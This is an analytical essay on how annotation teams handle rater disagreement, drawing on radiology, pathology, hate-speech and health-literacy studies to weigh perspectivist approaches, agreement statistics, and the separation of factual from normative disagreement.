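A team without an answer key can work out how accurate its raters are from how often they agree. If Ana, Ben and Carl err independently and each is equally accurate on both kinds of scan, Ana will agree with Ben on 58% of scans and with Carl on 58%, while Ben and Carl will agree with each other on only 52%. A rater's edge over guessing is twice her accuracy minus one, which is 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for each of the others. Two raters' rate of agreement is one plus the product of their edges, all divided by two. The three pairs give three equations, and solving them gives the accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% also solve the equations, so the team has to assume that its raters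 generally beat guessing.

The method fails when raters make the same mistakes, because it counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose that Ben and Carl learned from the same bad textbook and always give the same label, though each is still right only 60% of the time. They now agree with each other on 100% of scans and with Ana on 58%. The same equations then give an accuracy of 100% for Ben and Carl and 58% for Ana.

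Sparse labels are also a problem because nobody can estimate a rater's error rates from five labels. Xu and Jurgens describe a partial remedy called partial pooling. It treats raters as draws from a shared population, so estimates for raters with few labels stay close to the average. Later versions of the method also account for item difficulty, because a doctor who is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse on hard items.

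Perspectivists object instead to the method's assumptions that each item has one hidden correct label and that all disagreement comes from rater unreliability. If a minority of raters consistently applies a stricter standard of offense, the method will rate them as unreliable. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2025 alternative called NUTMEG, which estimates competence and infers labels separately for each demographic group. That may suit offensive comments, but it would make no sense to infer one correct diagnosis of a scan from older radiologists' labels and a different correct diagnosis of the same scan from younger radiologists' labels.

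### When experts make the same mistakes

Shared error is common in practice, as the radiology study reported in both *The Elephant in the Machine* and *As if sand were stone* shows. Thirteen radiologists separately judged 417 knee scans from MRNet, a public dataset from Stanford University, and said how confident they were in each judgment. The researchers also added five extra copies of each of two scans to check whether the radiologists' confidence was stable, which brought the total to 427. One paper describes the task as spotting abnormalities, the other as spotting tears of the meniscus or the anterior cruciate ligament.

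Judged against the labels that came with MRNet, the radiologists were right 81% of the time on average. The majority was wrong in 61 cases, about 14%. In 25 of those, at least ten of the thirteen radiologists chose the wrong label.

Independent errors can't explain these figures. Thirteen independent raters who are each right 81% of the time would produce a wrong majority about once in 200 cases, or roughly twice in the whole dataset. Ten or more of them would be wrong on the same case about once in 100,000 cases. Cabitza and colleagues point out that doctors misread difficult cases more often than easy ones, so most of a panel can misread the same difficult scan. Both papers also treat the MRNet labels as correct, so some of the 25 may be cases where the radiologists were right and the label was wrong.

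The radiologists' confidence didn't reveal their mistakes either. In *The Elephant in the Machine*, 57% of the wrong labels came with the highest levels of confidence. Checking each radiologist against the majority of the others gave an average accuracy of 87%, six points higher than the comparison with MRNet. This difference was not statistically significant in the test in *As if sand were stone*. That paper also found no significant difference in accuracy between simple majority votes and votes weighted by confidence or accuracy, for any size of panel. The radiologists were too similar in accuracy for the weights to change many results.

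The study therefore limits what we can conclude from the example of Ana. Weighting raters helps when they differ in skill and make different mistakes, but the raters on this panel were mostly similar in skill and mostly made the same mistakes.

Disagreement was still informative. Of the 322 cases in which at least ten radiologists agreed, the majority was wrong in 25, or 8%. In the remaining cases, where the vote was closer, it was wrong more than a third of the time. A hospital that kept the votes could send the contested scans for further tests, even if no way of counting them would give the right answer.

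Perspectivists who work on medicine now recommend something similar. In a 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues call unreliable labels perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning. They ask for several expert raters, a suitable method of combining their labels, explicit modeling of uncertainty and, where available, diagnoses made after death.

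### What agreement measures show

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs of labels that match, which was 0.82 in the knee study. Researchers usually prefer kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, while Fleiss's kappa handles three or more. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but is calculated from disagreement, and it handles missing labels better. In the knee study, kappa and alpha were both 0.63. Cabitza and colleagues' 2023 paper on perspectivism gives an alpha of 0.76 for the study, but both original reports give 0.63.

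Standards differ on whether 0.63 is good. According to *The Elephant in the Machine*, agreement counts as "substantial" from 0.61 on a popular scale from the 1970s, whereas Krippendorff recommended rejecting data whose agreement might fall below 0.667. The paper concedes that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

Kappa also depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two doctors examine 100 scans for a rare disease. They agree that 90 are healthy, and each reports the disease in five scans that the other calls healthy. Because each doctor calls 95% of scans healthy, they would agree on 90.5% by chance. They actually agree on 90%, so kappa is slightly below zero. If each had reported the disease in half the scans, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. The low kappa reflects an important fact, that the doctors never agreed that a patient was sick, though researchers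 often call this kind of result a paradox.

Agreement also depends on the choice of categories. In *Interobserver Agreement for Endometrial Cancer Characteristics Evaluated on Biopsy Material*, six pathologists graded cancers of the lining of the womb. For the same pathologists and tumors, kappa was 0.36 with three grades and 0.64 with two. The disagreement came almost entirely from the middle grade, for which kappa was 0.09.

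To show that experts disagree "even in medicine", the perspectivists Cabitza and colleagues cite kappas of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer, 0.29 for spotting signs of poor blood supply in heart recordings, and 0.23 for finding a wave pattern in brain recordings. (Their text swaps the heart and brain recordings, but the titles in their reference list show which is which.) The figures do show that experts disagree, but kappa can be this low even when every case has a right answer.

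Sometimes there is direct evidence that differences in skill contribute to disagreement. In *Diagnostic Consistency and Morphological Limits of Extraovarian Lesions in Ovarian Serous Tumors*, six pathologists examined 33 biopsies and decided whether growths outside the ovary were spreading cancer or noninvasive deposits of a milder tumor. Agreement with the consensus diagnosis ranged from 0.47 to 0.70 for general pathologists and was at least 0.745 for specialists in gynecology. Disagreement that came purely from outlook would be unlikely to shrink so much with training. However, the specialists may just have learned the same conventions, and a consensus is weaker evidence than the patient's later course.

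Long discussion doesn't always settle a factual question either. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which experts disagreed more than half the time when identifying Parkinson's disease. Structured group deliberation didn't remove all the disagreement, even though each patient either had the disease or didn't.

Not every medical task has a clear right answer, though. A pathologist who calls a tumor grade 2 is partly describing its cells and partly applying a cutoff that a committee set on a continuum. When two competent pathologists grade a borderline tumor differently, perhaps neither has made an error.

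### Telling mistakes from reasonable differences

When raters give different labels that are each plausible, researchers call this *human label variation*. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* explains that the term, unlike "disagreement", doesn't imply that somebody must be wrong. A label that is wrong by the task's own standard is a rater error.

That standard can change. If a news article says "Berlin decided", one rater may label "Berlin" as a place and another as an organization, since the word refers to a government. Both labels are reasonable if the guidelines don't cover such cases. Once the team adds a rule that a city's name counts as an organization when it refers to a government, "place" becomes an error. Such rules can remove some variation, but the team shouldn't treat earlier labels that break them as evidence that raters were careless.

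*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* also separates two reasons why careful raters differ. An item is ambiguous if it lacks information that a reader needs, as when a threat contains a word that could refer to a woman or a dog. It is "polyphonic" if its meaning is clear but people can reasonably judge it differently, as with "I hate boomers", where the question is whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. An ambiguous item may well have a right answer that raters can't see, and more context would help. More context wouldn't settle what counts as a target. The paper adds that even a subjective task contains some items with only one sensible label, such as an open call to exclude a group from society. Whether a right answer exists is thus often a question about the item rather than the whole task. (Items that mix factual questions with questions of value are harder to classify.)

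Teams have three main ways to find errors among the variation in labels. The most common is to mix in control items, whose right labels they already know. These work well for catching people who click at random, but a short test is unreliable. If a team requires eight right answers out of ten, a rater who is right only 60% of the time will pass about one time in six, and a rater who is right 90% of the time will fail about one time in fourteen. Raters can also be penalized for honest disagreement. A team that uses "I hate boomers" as a control item is testing whether raters share its opinion, so it should choose only items that the guidelines clearly settle.

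Repeated labeling can reveal errors without an answer key. The team shows a rater the same item again after an interval, ideally without telling her. If the item has a right label and she gives it two different ones, she was wrong at least once. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read the same 65 lung scans twice. The most consistent radiologist gave conflicting readings on 11 scans and the least consistent on 21, so at least 21 of the least consistent radiologist's 130 readings must have been wrong. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

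Some of that inconsistency surely came from carelessness. But a rater may also give a subjective item different labels because she finds it a close call, and both labels may be defensible. The check also misses mistakes that a rater makes consistently. A radiologist who wrongly believes a certain harmless shadow is a tumor will make the same error every time and look reliable.

Asking raters to explain their labels can reveal some errors. For *VariErr NLI*, a 2024 dataset, raters explained their labels and then judged whether the explanations were valid. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* cites it among methods for separating errors from differences in perspective. The task is natural language inference, in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the second is "A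 musician is giving a concert". One rater says the second follows, because people usually play on stages for an audience. Another says it doesn't, because he may be rehearsing. A third says the sentences contradict each other, because the man is holding a violin. When the raters review these explanations, they can accept the first two and reject the third, because that rater misread the first sentence.

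Checking raters' explanations is better than counting votes, because it can keep a lone rater's well-reasoned label and reject a popular label given for a bad reason. But it costs more, and if the checkers all share a false belief, they will approve an explanation that relies on it. Raters may also invent a respectable reason for a label they chose on a whim, or fail to put a good reason into words.

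### Scoring answers against official guidance

The recent study *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* tested perspectivist ideas on a task with an official answer key. Fieldworkers asked 299 people in Ecuador and Peru, including many from Indigenous communities, about COVID-19. Four students at an American university then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on how well they matched guidance from the World Health Organization and national health ministries. The dataset has 17,305 scores for 6,323 answers, or about 2.7 per answer.

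The paper reports that differences between questions account for about 34% of the variance in scores and differences between raters for only about 1%. It concludes that disagreement comes mainly from the difficulty of the questions rather than from the raters. The figures don't establish this, because they describe variation in all the scores, including variation between the people who answered. If everyone knew how the virus spreads but few knew whether they could reuse a mask, the questions would differ greatly in their average scores even if the raters agreed on every answer. The 1% measures only how much raters differed in overall strictness. If two raters were equally strict on average but disagreed about which answers were good, their disagreement would be counted in the remaining 65%, along with differences in what people knew.

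The paper's other main result, which is more useful, comes from sorting the questions by how well the raters agreed on them and repeating the comparisons within each group. Overall, city dwellers scored higher than rural people, at 0.70 against 0.64. Their lead was larger on questions with high agreement, but rural people did better on questions with medium agreement, and there was no clear difference on questions with low agreement. The advantage of more educated people also disappeared on the medium-agreement questions, and the ranking of the two countries reversed.

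The groups contain different questions, so the paper's claim that these reversals make strong perspectivism "statistically necessary" for valid conclusions in such tasks goes too far. Rural people may have known more about the topics that happened to fall in the middle group, and then a perfect answer key would show the same reversal. By the paper's own account, its analysis can't establish a causal link between disagreement and the social differences.

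The reversals are still a good reason to keep the separate scores. A health ministry that saw only the averages might send its information campaign to the countryside without learning that the urban lead depended on which questions it counted. To check, it would need to know where the raters disagreed. It could then ask better questions or clarify the scoring rules. It could do all this and still believe that every question had a correct answer, although the paper warns that official guidance may not fully capture local knowledge or other valid interpretations.

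## Can factual disagreement be separated from normative disagreement?

Perspectivists can answer both the charge of relativism and the objection about right answers by correcting raters on facts and preserving their differences on values. If a rater says that a healthy scan shows a tumor, the team fixes the label. If a rater says that a joke about priests is acceptable, the team keeps that label alongside the labels of raters who disagree. Perspectivists then don't have to treat a misdiagnosis as a perspective or claim that truth in general depends on a standpoint.

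*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how Americans evaluate political images, comes close to stating this rule. It recommends a single label for factual coding, such as whether a bill has passed, and the full spread of labels for evaluative tasks, such as judging tone or toxicity. But it acknowledges that disagreement that a better design would remove can't be cleanly separated from disagreement that reflects who the raters are, and that many items contain both.

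### Descriptive and prescriptive labeling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which invites raters to give their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief that the team has written into its guidelines. This well-known distinction concerns whose beliefs the labels express, so it doesn't separate facts from values, though it may appear to. A researcher who wants to know how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while an engineer whose model must enforce a social media company's policy needs prescriptive ones, whether or not the raters like the policy.

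To show the contrast, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a kappa of only 0.20. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 0.78. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and reached 0.15.

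Since the posts were the same, the difference in agreement came from the instructions. The short definition seems to have had no effect, and raters who had only that definition apparently relied on their own views. The high kappa shows that raters could apply the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't show that the guidelines were right about what is hateful.

It is tempting to match descriptive labeling with values and prescriptive labeling with facts. But Röttger and colleagues say that their distinction applies to all data annotation, even marking nouns and verbs, and that the choice depends on what the dataset is for. All four combinations make sense:

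| | Raters give their own beliefs (descriptive) | Raters apply a given standard (prescriptive) |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual question** | "Do you think this vaccine causes infertility?" | "Does this scan show a tumor, by the hospital's protocol?" |
| **Normative question** | "Do you feel this post is hateful?" | "Does this post break the site's hate speech policy?" |

A team needs to decide what its labels are for before it can decide which ones to correct. A rater who says that a vaccine causes infertility may be wrong about the vaccine, but a health ministry studying rumors should keep her label because it wants to know what people believe. A rater who labels a slur harmless because he sincerely finds it so has made an error if his job was to apply a policy that bans the slur, even though he disagrees with the policy over values.

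Prescriptive labeling also leaves a normative question to answer, but whoever writes the guidelines answers it instead of the raters. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in this, since people can read the guidelines and object to them. But guidelines always have gaps, and raters fill them with their own judgment. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that many projects mix the two approaches, often without saying so. For instance, a team might accept either "painting" or "bird" for a painting of a bird but reject "cat".

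The same choice arises when language models do the labeling. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) argues that prescriptive guidelines matter even more for models, because a model can't ask what an unclear instruction means, as a human rater can. A team could let the model flag unclear items instead, but someone would still have to decide how to label them.

### When raters judge a rule instead of its parts

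A team might try to separate facts from values by having raters report only facts and a program apply a written rule that supplies the value judgment. For example, if raters report that a comment contains a threat and the forum bans threats, the program concludes that the comment breaks the rules. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether verdicts assembled this way match the ones people give directly.

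The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule banned anything that had at least one of three features. The pet code, for example, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or comments that could arguably have at least one banned feature.

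In all, 3,373 people in the United States and Canada labeled these items through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each item, 20 people saw only a list of the three features and marked the ones that were present. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone marked at least one. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. (The paper calls the first set of labels "descriptive", but in a different sense from Röttger and colleagues. "Feature labels" and "direct verdicts" are clearer names.)

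People were less likely to say that an item broke the rule than to report a banned feature, even though an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of those features. For meals and dogs, the average share of raters whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher with feature labels than with direct verdicts. For clothing and comments, the gap was less than 8 points.

When the researchers tested each item separately, the two methods gave significantly different results for 37.8% of meals, and for up to 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. The results differed significantly for only 3.5% of comments, which is no more than would be expected by chance if the methods didn't differ. The average gap for comments was still statistically significant, but the evidence is weakest for comments, the setting that most resembles hate speech data.

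Feature labels still differed from the direct verdicts when a further group marked the features knowing what the judgment was about, for example whether the clothes could be worn to an office or school. Missing context could have explained the difference, since an outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. For meals and dogs, the context made no significant difference to the feature labels.

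The gap also appeared in classifiers. The researchers trained some on feature labels and others on direct verdicts, then tested them all against direct verdicts for new items. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often flagged items that people had let pass. Training on feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

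Classifiers unsurprisingly predict direct verdicts better after training on them. The test also assumes that classifiers should reproduce direct verdicts. Someone who thinks people are too lenient could conclude that combining features with a rule gives more consistent enforcement, and Balagopalan and colleagues call it an open question which method of judging is correct.

They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that a skirt counts as short. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should answer "short" whenever the chance is above 50%. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, she should find a violation only when the chance is above two-thirds, so she lets the skirt pass. Her answers differ even though her belief about the skirt is the same. This explanation is plausible,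 but the gap was largest for meals and dogs, where a false accusation seems least likely to hurt anyone.

People may also consider what a rule is for. If a school bans sugary meals to protect children's health, a rater might allow a bowl of fruit even though she thinks it is high in sugar. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' judgments about whether someone had broken a rule tracked human judgments and depended on the rule's purpose as well as its wording. If this finding holds, a team that replaces its raters with models may see a similar gap between judgments of fact and judgments about whether a rule was broken.

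A third possibility is that asking about more features creates more chances for error. If a rater wrongly marks each absent feature 10% of the time, she will mark at least one of three in 27% of cases, while a single question about the rule gives her only one chance to err. This can't fully explain the difference, because people who gave direct verdicts also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. Asking them about the features before the verdict made no significant difference to the verdict.

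The experiment doesn't cleanly compare facts with values. As the paper acknowledges, there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dog is "large", and people who gave direct verdicts were applying the researchers' rule rather than their own values. The experiment does show that a team can't assume it has reproduced human judgment by collecting features and applying a rule to them. A team that wants to separate factual from normative disagreement should also ask raters for the overall verdict and investigate when it differs from the rule's result. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend telling raters what the labels are for, including whether anyone will be punished because of them.

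### Splitting a question about a vaccine

Suppose ten raters answer the question "Is this post about a vaccine harmful?" The post reads: "My cousin got this shot and now she can't have kids. Keep your daughters away from it." Six say "harmful" and four say "not harmful". The question combines at least four others.

**What does the post claim?** It says that the cousin had the vaccine and is infertile, and implies that the vaccine caused it. The raters should be similar to the people who will see the post, because the aim is to learn what message those people will take from it. Although this is a factual question, the differences between raters are worth preserving. If three in ten raters think the writer is being sarcastic, that share is an estimate of how much of the audience will read the post that way.

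**Is the claim true?** The cousin's story may be accurate even if the vaccine did not cause her infertility. Specialists who know the evidence should judge whether the vaccine causes infertility, and a vote among laypeople is very weak evidence. If the specialists disagree, the team should look for better evidence and report any remaining doubt as a probability, not as the share of specialists on each side.

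**What is the post likely to cause?** Doctors know what happens to people who skip a vaccine, but they may know little about how posts change minds. Experiments and vaccination records are better evidence than anyone's hunch. Suppose a million people will see the post, and estimates of how many will skip the vaccine because of it range from 10 to 1,000. These are all estimates of the same number, so the team should keep the range only until it can narrow it.

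**How much risk is acceptable?** Two people can agree that the post will lead 100 viewers to skip the vaccine and that one of those viewers will become seriously ill. One may want the site to remove the post, while the other thinks people must be free to describe what happened to their families. This disagreement is normative, so the rule is to preserve it. The people to ask include those who would bear the risk and those whose speech the site would restrict, though a team may still limit which values it accepts.

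The last question works best when it includes the facts raters should assume, as in "If a post like this led 100 of its million viewers to skip the vaccine, should the site leave it up?" Raters with different guesses about the post's effects can then answer the same question.

Splitting the original question can change how to interpret the 6–4 vote. Suppose that two of the four who said "not harmful" believe the vaccine does cause infertility, so they see the post as a useful warning. Another took it as sarcasm, and only the fourth objects to restricting speech. The soft label of 0.4 combines a false belief, a different reading and a difference in values. The team can't flip the labels of the two who believe the false claim without asking them again. After learning that the claim is false, one of them might still call the post harmless because she thinks nobody would believe it.

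Researchers have split questions this way before. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) measured hate speech with a list of separate statements. Some are about the post's content ("This post encourages violence"), some about its effects, such as mental distress to the target, and some about its accuracy ("This post refers to rumors that are untrue"). Raters usually can't tell whether a rumor is untrue just by reading it, so a team also has to choose the right people for each question.

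Splitting a label into narrower questions may also leave much of the disagreement in place. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026), experts wanted to sort sentences from commercial documents by the reason they give for buying something: performance, brand and user experience, or safety and legal obligation. The experts broke each category into three yes/no questions. Raters still disagreed, mostly about a few of the nine questions. Nearly half of the sentences that fit any category fit more than one, so giving each sentence a single category, as planned, would have required breaking ties arbitrarily.

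To find the troublesome questions, Rair and colleagues counted only sentences for which at least one rater had answered "yes". Otherwise, a question about a rare feature looks reliable just because raters agree that most sentences lack it. The method shows where raters disagree, but not whether the question was vague or the raters reasonably differed.

A record of each rater's reasons would help separate factual from normative disagreement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters don't usually record which guideline they relied on, so the connection between the guideline and the label is lost.

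### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Some questions are hard to split into factual and normative parts because a single word both describes and evaluates. Philosophers call such words "thick". Vayrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, gives examples such as "kind", "selfish" and "cruel". Calling someone cruel criticizes them and also partly describes what they did. "Bad" is a thin word because it criticizes without describing much about the act.

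"Toxic" seems to be a thick term. According to a common definition, which *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023) used in its instructions to a language model, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make readers want to leave a discussion". A site could measure whether readers leave, but calling a comment unreasonable is an evaluation, and "rude" is itself a thick word. An article in Tech Policy Press, *Examining the use of the words health and toxicity in content moderation*, describes researchers' complaint that companies treat toxicity as a scientific quantity, although people interpret the definition through their own values.

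If a thick word like "toxic" just combines a description with an evaluation, a team can list the features that make a comment toxic, correct raters who overlook them, and ask separately whether such comments are bad. Philosophers disagree about whether the description and evaluation can be separated this way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains. John McDowell argued, roughly, that they can't, because someone who doesn't share or at least understand the outlook behind a word like "cruel" couldn't tell how it applies to new cases. For example, a dentist and a bully may both knowingly cause pain, and it takes some sense of what is wrong with cruelty to see why only the bully is cruel. If McDowell is right, raters can't use a list of neutral features to work out which new comments are toxic.

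Philippa Foot's argument raises a different problem for the rule. She held that facts can settle whether behavior is rude, because someone who accepts that it offends people by showing a lack of respect can't sensibly deny that it is rude. A rater who did deny it would be making a mistake about an evaluation, but under the rule, teams correct only mistakes about facts.

A team can label data without settling this debate. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) asked raters about overall toxicity and also about profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. Profanity is fairly easy to spot without evaluating the comment. Insults are harder because the instructions define them partly as "inflammatory" or "negative" language. Narrower questions therefore reduce the evaluative part of a judgment but don't remove it.

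Raters may also disagree because they understand a word differently. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification of Textual Hate Speech in English* (2025) notes that hate speech is a contested concept and that datasets often rely on different understandings of it. If one rater counts only attacks on protected groups as hate speech and another counts any vicious insult, they can label a comment differently even when they agree about all the facts and about how bad the comment is. A shared definition would end that dispute, but choosing which definition a forum will enforce is a normative decision.

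### Values that rest on false beliefs

A rater might label the comment "Keep refugees out of our schools" as acceptable because she believes that refugee children carry a dangerous disease. Another might give it the same label because he thinks a country owes nothing to noncitizens. Her label depends on a factual mistake, though both appear to express values. A team that preserves her label as a difference in values also preserves the mistake.

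The obvious test is to give the rater accurate information and ask her again. If she changes her label, it depended on the false belief. If she keeps the label and offers a new reason, the belief may have been an excuse. Balagopalan and colleagues describe psychology experiments in which people with mixed views of the facts shifted toward whatever supported the verdict they were forming. A rater may therefore believe a false rumor about refugees because she dislikes them, in which case correcting the rumor won't change much.

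A team should also test the majority's beliefs. In the vaccine example, some of the six who said "harmful" may have greatly overestimated how many people the post would persuade. If the team checks only the beliefs behind the minority's labels, it will treat the majority's view as correct by default, which is what perspectivists objected to.

Some raters will keep a bigoted label even after all their relevant factual errors are corrected. Their disagreement is then normative, so a team following the rule would preserve it. Separating facts from values can therefore remove the false beliefs in a prejudice, but it gives the team no reason to reject the rest.

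### Disputed historical narratives

People can also disagree without making incompatible claims, by choosing different facts to mention. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. Of 119 sources, only two appeared in more than one edition. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported a pro-Romanian account, while in the Hungarian article about a quarter supported each side.

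These figures have limits. A language model classified the citations, and the native speakers who checked its work may have shared their countries' biases, as the paper acknowledges. Editors also naturally cite books in languages they can read, and the paper has no comparison with uncontroversial topics. Still, the paper is right that an article can use careful language, and perhaps contain no false sentence, while giving a one-sided account through its choice of sources.

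Raters may disagree about whether an article that omits an event is neutral, even if they all accept every sentence in it, so correcting them on the facts may not help. Their disagreement isn't simply about values either, since historians can give reasons for thinking that the omitted event mattered. For example, according to Creanga and colleagues, Russian Wikipedia hardly mentioned the deportations that followed the Soviet takeover of Bessarabia in 1940 for almost two decades. Whether the deportations happened is a factual question, but how much space they deserve depends on what they explain about the period and on whose suffering the writer thinks is important.

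Sources can also contradict each other about facts. In an example from Creanga and colleagues, one source gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500. Averaging them produces 8,250, a number neither source supports. It is better to report both figures with their sources, then check which has better evidence. Creanga and colleagues warn that without such checks, preserving a conflict can create false balance between history and pseudohistory.

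Its own test of summaries illustrates the danger. The researchers told a language model to keep the two sides' claims separate and attribute each one, and its summary received a perfect score for neutrality, against 0.47 for a plain request to summarize. But another language model gave the scores, and the researchers defined neutrality as representing the conflict and attributing claims without endorsing either side, which is almost what they had told the first model to do. By that definition, a summary that presented well-documented deportations alongside a flat denial of them could also score perfectly.

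### If moral questions have right answers

The rule treats facts and values differently partly because it seems that people can be wrong only about facts. Moral realists reject this, holding that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, a rater who finds slavery acceptable is mistaken, just like a radiologist who misses a tumor. Röttger and colleagues write that for hate speech "there is no single objective truth", and a realist may well disagree. If the realist is right, it is no longer obvious why a team should correct the radiologist's label but keep the rater's.

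Moral answers are harder to check than factual ones. A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong, but no later test can show that a moral judgment was. Statistical methods that estimate raters' accuracy from their agreement don't solve this problem. In a society where most people accepted slavery, these methods would have rated abolitionists as unreliable. A moral realist therefore has good reason to keep dissenting labels, because the dissenters may be right and the team has no simple way to find out.

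A team that can't tell which annotators are right has a reason to preserve their labels, whether the question is about facts or values. A post's effect on a million viewers may be harder to establish than the wrongness of torturing someone for fun. If moral realism is true, the case for keeping disagreement as evidence also applies to moral questions, though a realist can still discount a moral judgment that comes from prejudice or bad reasoning.

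A second reason to preserve differences is that being right about a moral question doesn't give a company the authority to impose the answer. A doctor may be right that a patient should have an operation, but the patient still has the right to refuse it. Fleisig and colleagues quote Edenberg and Wood, who observe that free societies continue to disagree about "key normative questions" but still find fair terms of cooperation. Moral realists can accept this, since they can also hold that morality requires fairness to people with mistaken views.

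Realism does not imply that every normative question has exactly one right answer. A knitting forum and a political forum can reasonably set different limits on rudeness, and each may have several acceptable limits.

If moral realism is true, a team can't defend keeping a racist's label by saying that nobody can be wrong about values, so it needs another reason, such as studying how common the view is. If realism is false, the team can still call the label wrong by its own standard, just as a relativist can. Either way, the difference between facts and values doesn't settle whether the label should influence the system.

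## Can preserving all views entrench prejudice?

When a rater who despises immigrants labels an attack on them "not hateful", he changes one entry in a dataset. People who say perspectivism dignifies his bigotry worry about four possible consequences. The team may store his label as a valid answer. The label may shift the target that a classifier learns from. The finished system may repeat his judgment on new comments. Someone may also cite the dataset as proof that his view is respectable, since a fair share of raters hold it.

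Storing the label does little by itself, because it only records what the annotator chose. The team would endorse his judgment only if it called every stored label valid.

People could cite a dataset that preserves all views to defend prejudice, which is a problem for public debate rather than for classifiers. "Three in ten raters found this acceptable, so it's a legitimate opinion" is a bad argument, because the number of people who hold a view doesn't justify it. Bad arguments still persuade people, and experiments on labels and classifiers can't show how often this one does. But people could also cite a majority label to defend prejudice. If most raters were bigoted and labeled a hateful post "not hateful", a dataset that recorded only that label would help their case more than one that also showed how many raters had objected.

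Researchers have studied more directly whether prejudiced raters label differently and whether classifiers learn from them.

### Do prejudiced raters label differently?

The most direct evidence comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). In its first experiment, 641 Americans read the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were harmless and written in African American English (a variety common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords but attacked nobody. The raters scored how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questionnaires about their attitudes. One questionnaire measured racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment toward minorities.

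Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). The second correlation, when squared, means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in racism ratings, which is a lot for one questionnaire. Some of this association is almost inevitable, because few people find their own opinions offensive and one of the five posts played down anti-Black racism, the kind of view the questionnaire measures.

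The second experiment was closer to how datasets are usually built. A smaller group of 173 raters judged 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, although the experiment measured each attitude with only one question.

Sap and colleagues also say in their summary that raters with racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In the first experiment, racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with racism ratings, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and no significant link with offensiveness ratings. In the second, the link with offensiveness ratings fell just short of significance, and there was no significant link with racism ratings.

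Raters' race mattered less than their attitudes. In the first experiment, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 on a five-point scale, and White raters gave them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, contrary to the hypothesis that White raters would find them more offensive. Recruiting raters by race alone may therefore do little to change how many prejudiced labels a team collects.

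Stereotypes milder than open racism may also affect labels. For the first of three studies in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,228 American adults and kept the 857 who passed checks on their understanding of hate speech. About half were Democrats and half Republicans. Participants rated the warmth and competence of typical members of eight groups, including Muslims, women and communists, on an eight-point scale. They then judged 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, that earlier raters had disagreed on.

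People gave 3% more "hate" labels to posts about a group for each extra point of competence they saw in it, or about 23% more over the whole scale. The warmth they saw in a group made no significant difference. People seem somewhat less likely to recognize attacks on groups they look down on, at least when a post is borderline.

### Later tests with mixed results

Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, asked 43 British crowd workers to label 1,600 posts for sexism or misogyny. Compared with workers who had moderate scores for hostile "neosexism", which includes the belief that feminism unfairly disadvantages men, workers with high scores had about a fifth of the odds of calling a post sexist. A preference for social hierarchy had a similar effect. The estimates are very imprecise because there were so few workers.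 For neosexism, the data are consistent with odds anywhere from about 7% to 70% of those for workers with moderate scores.

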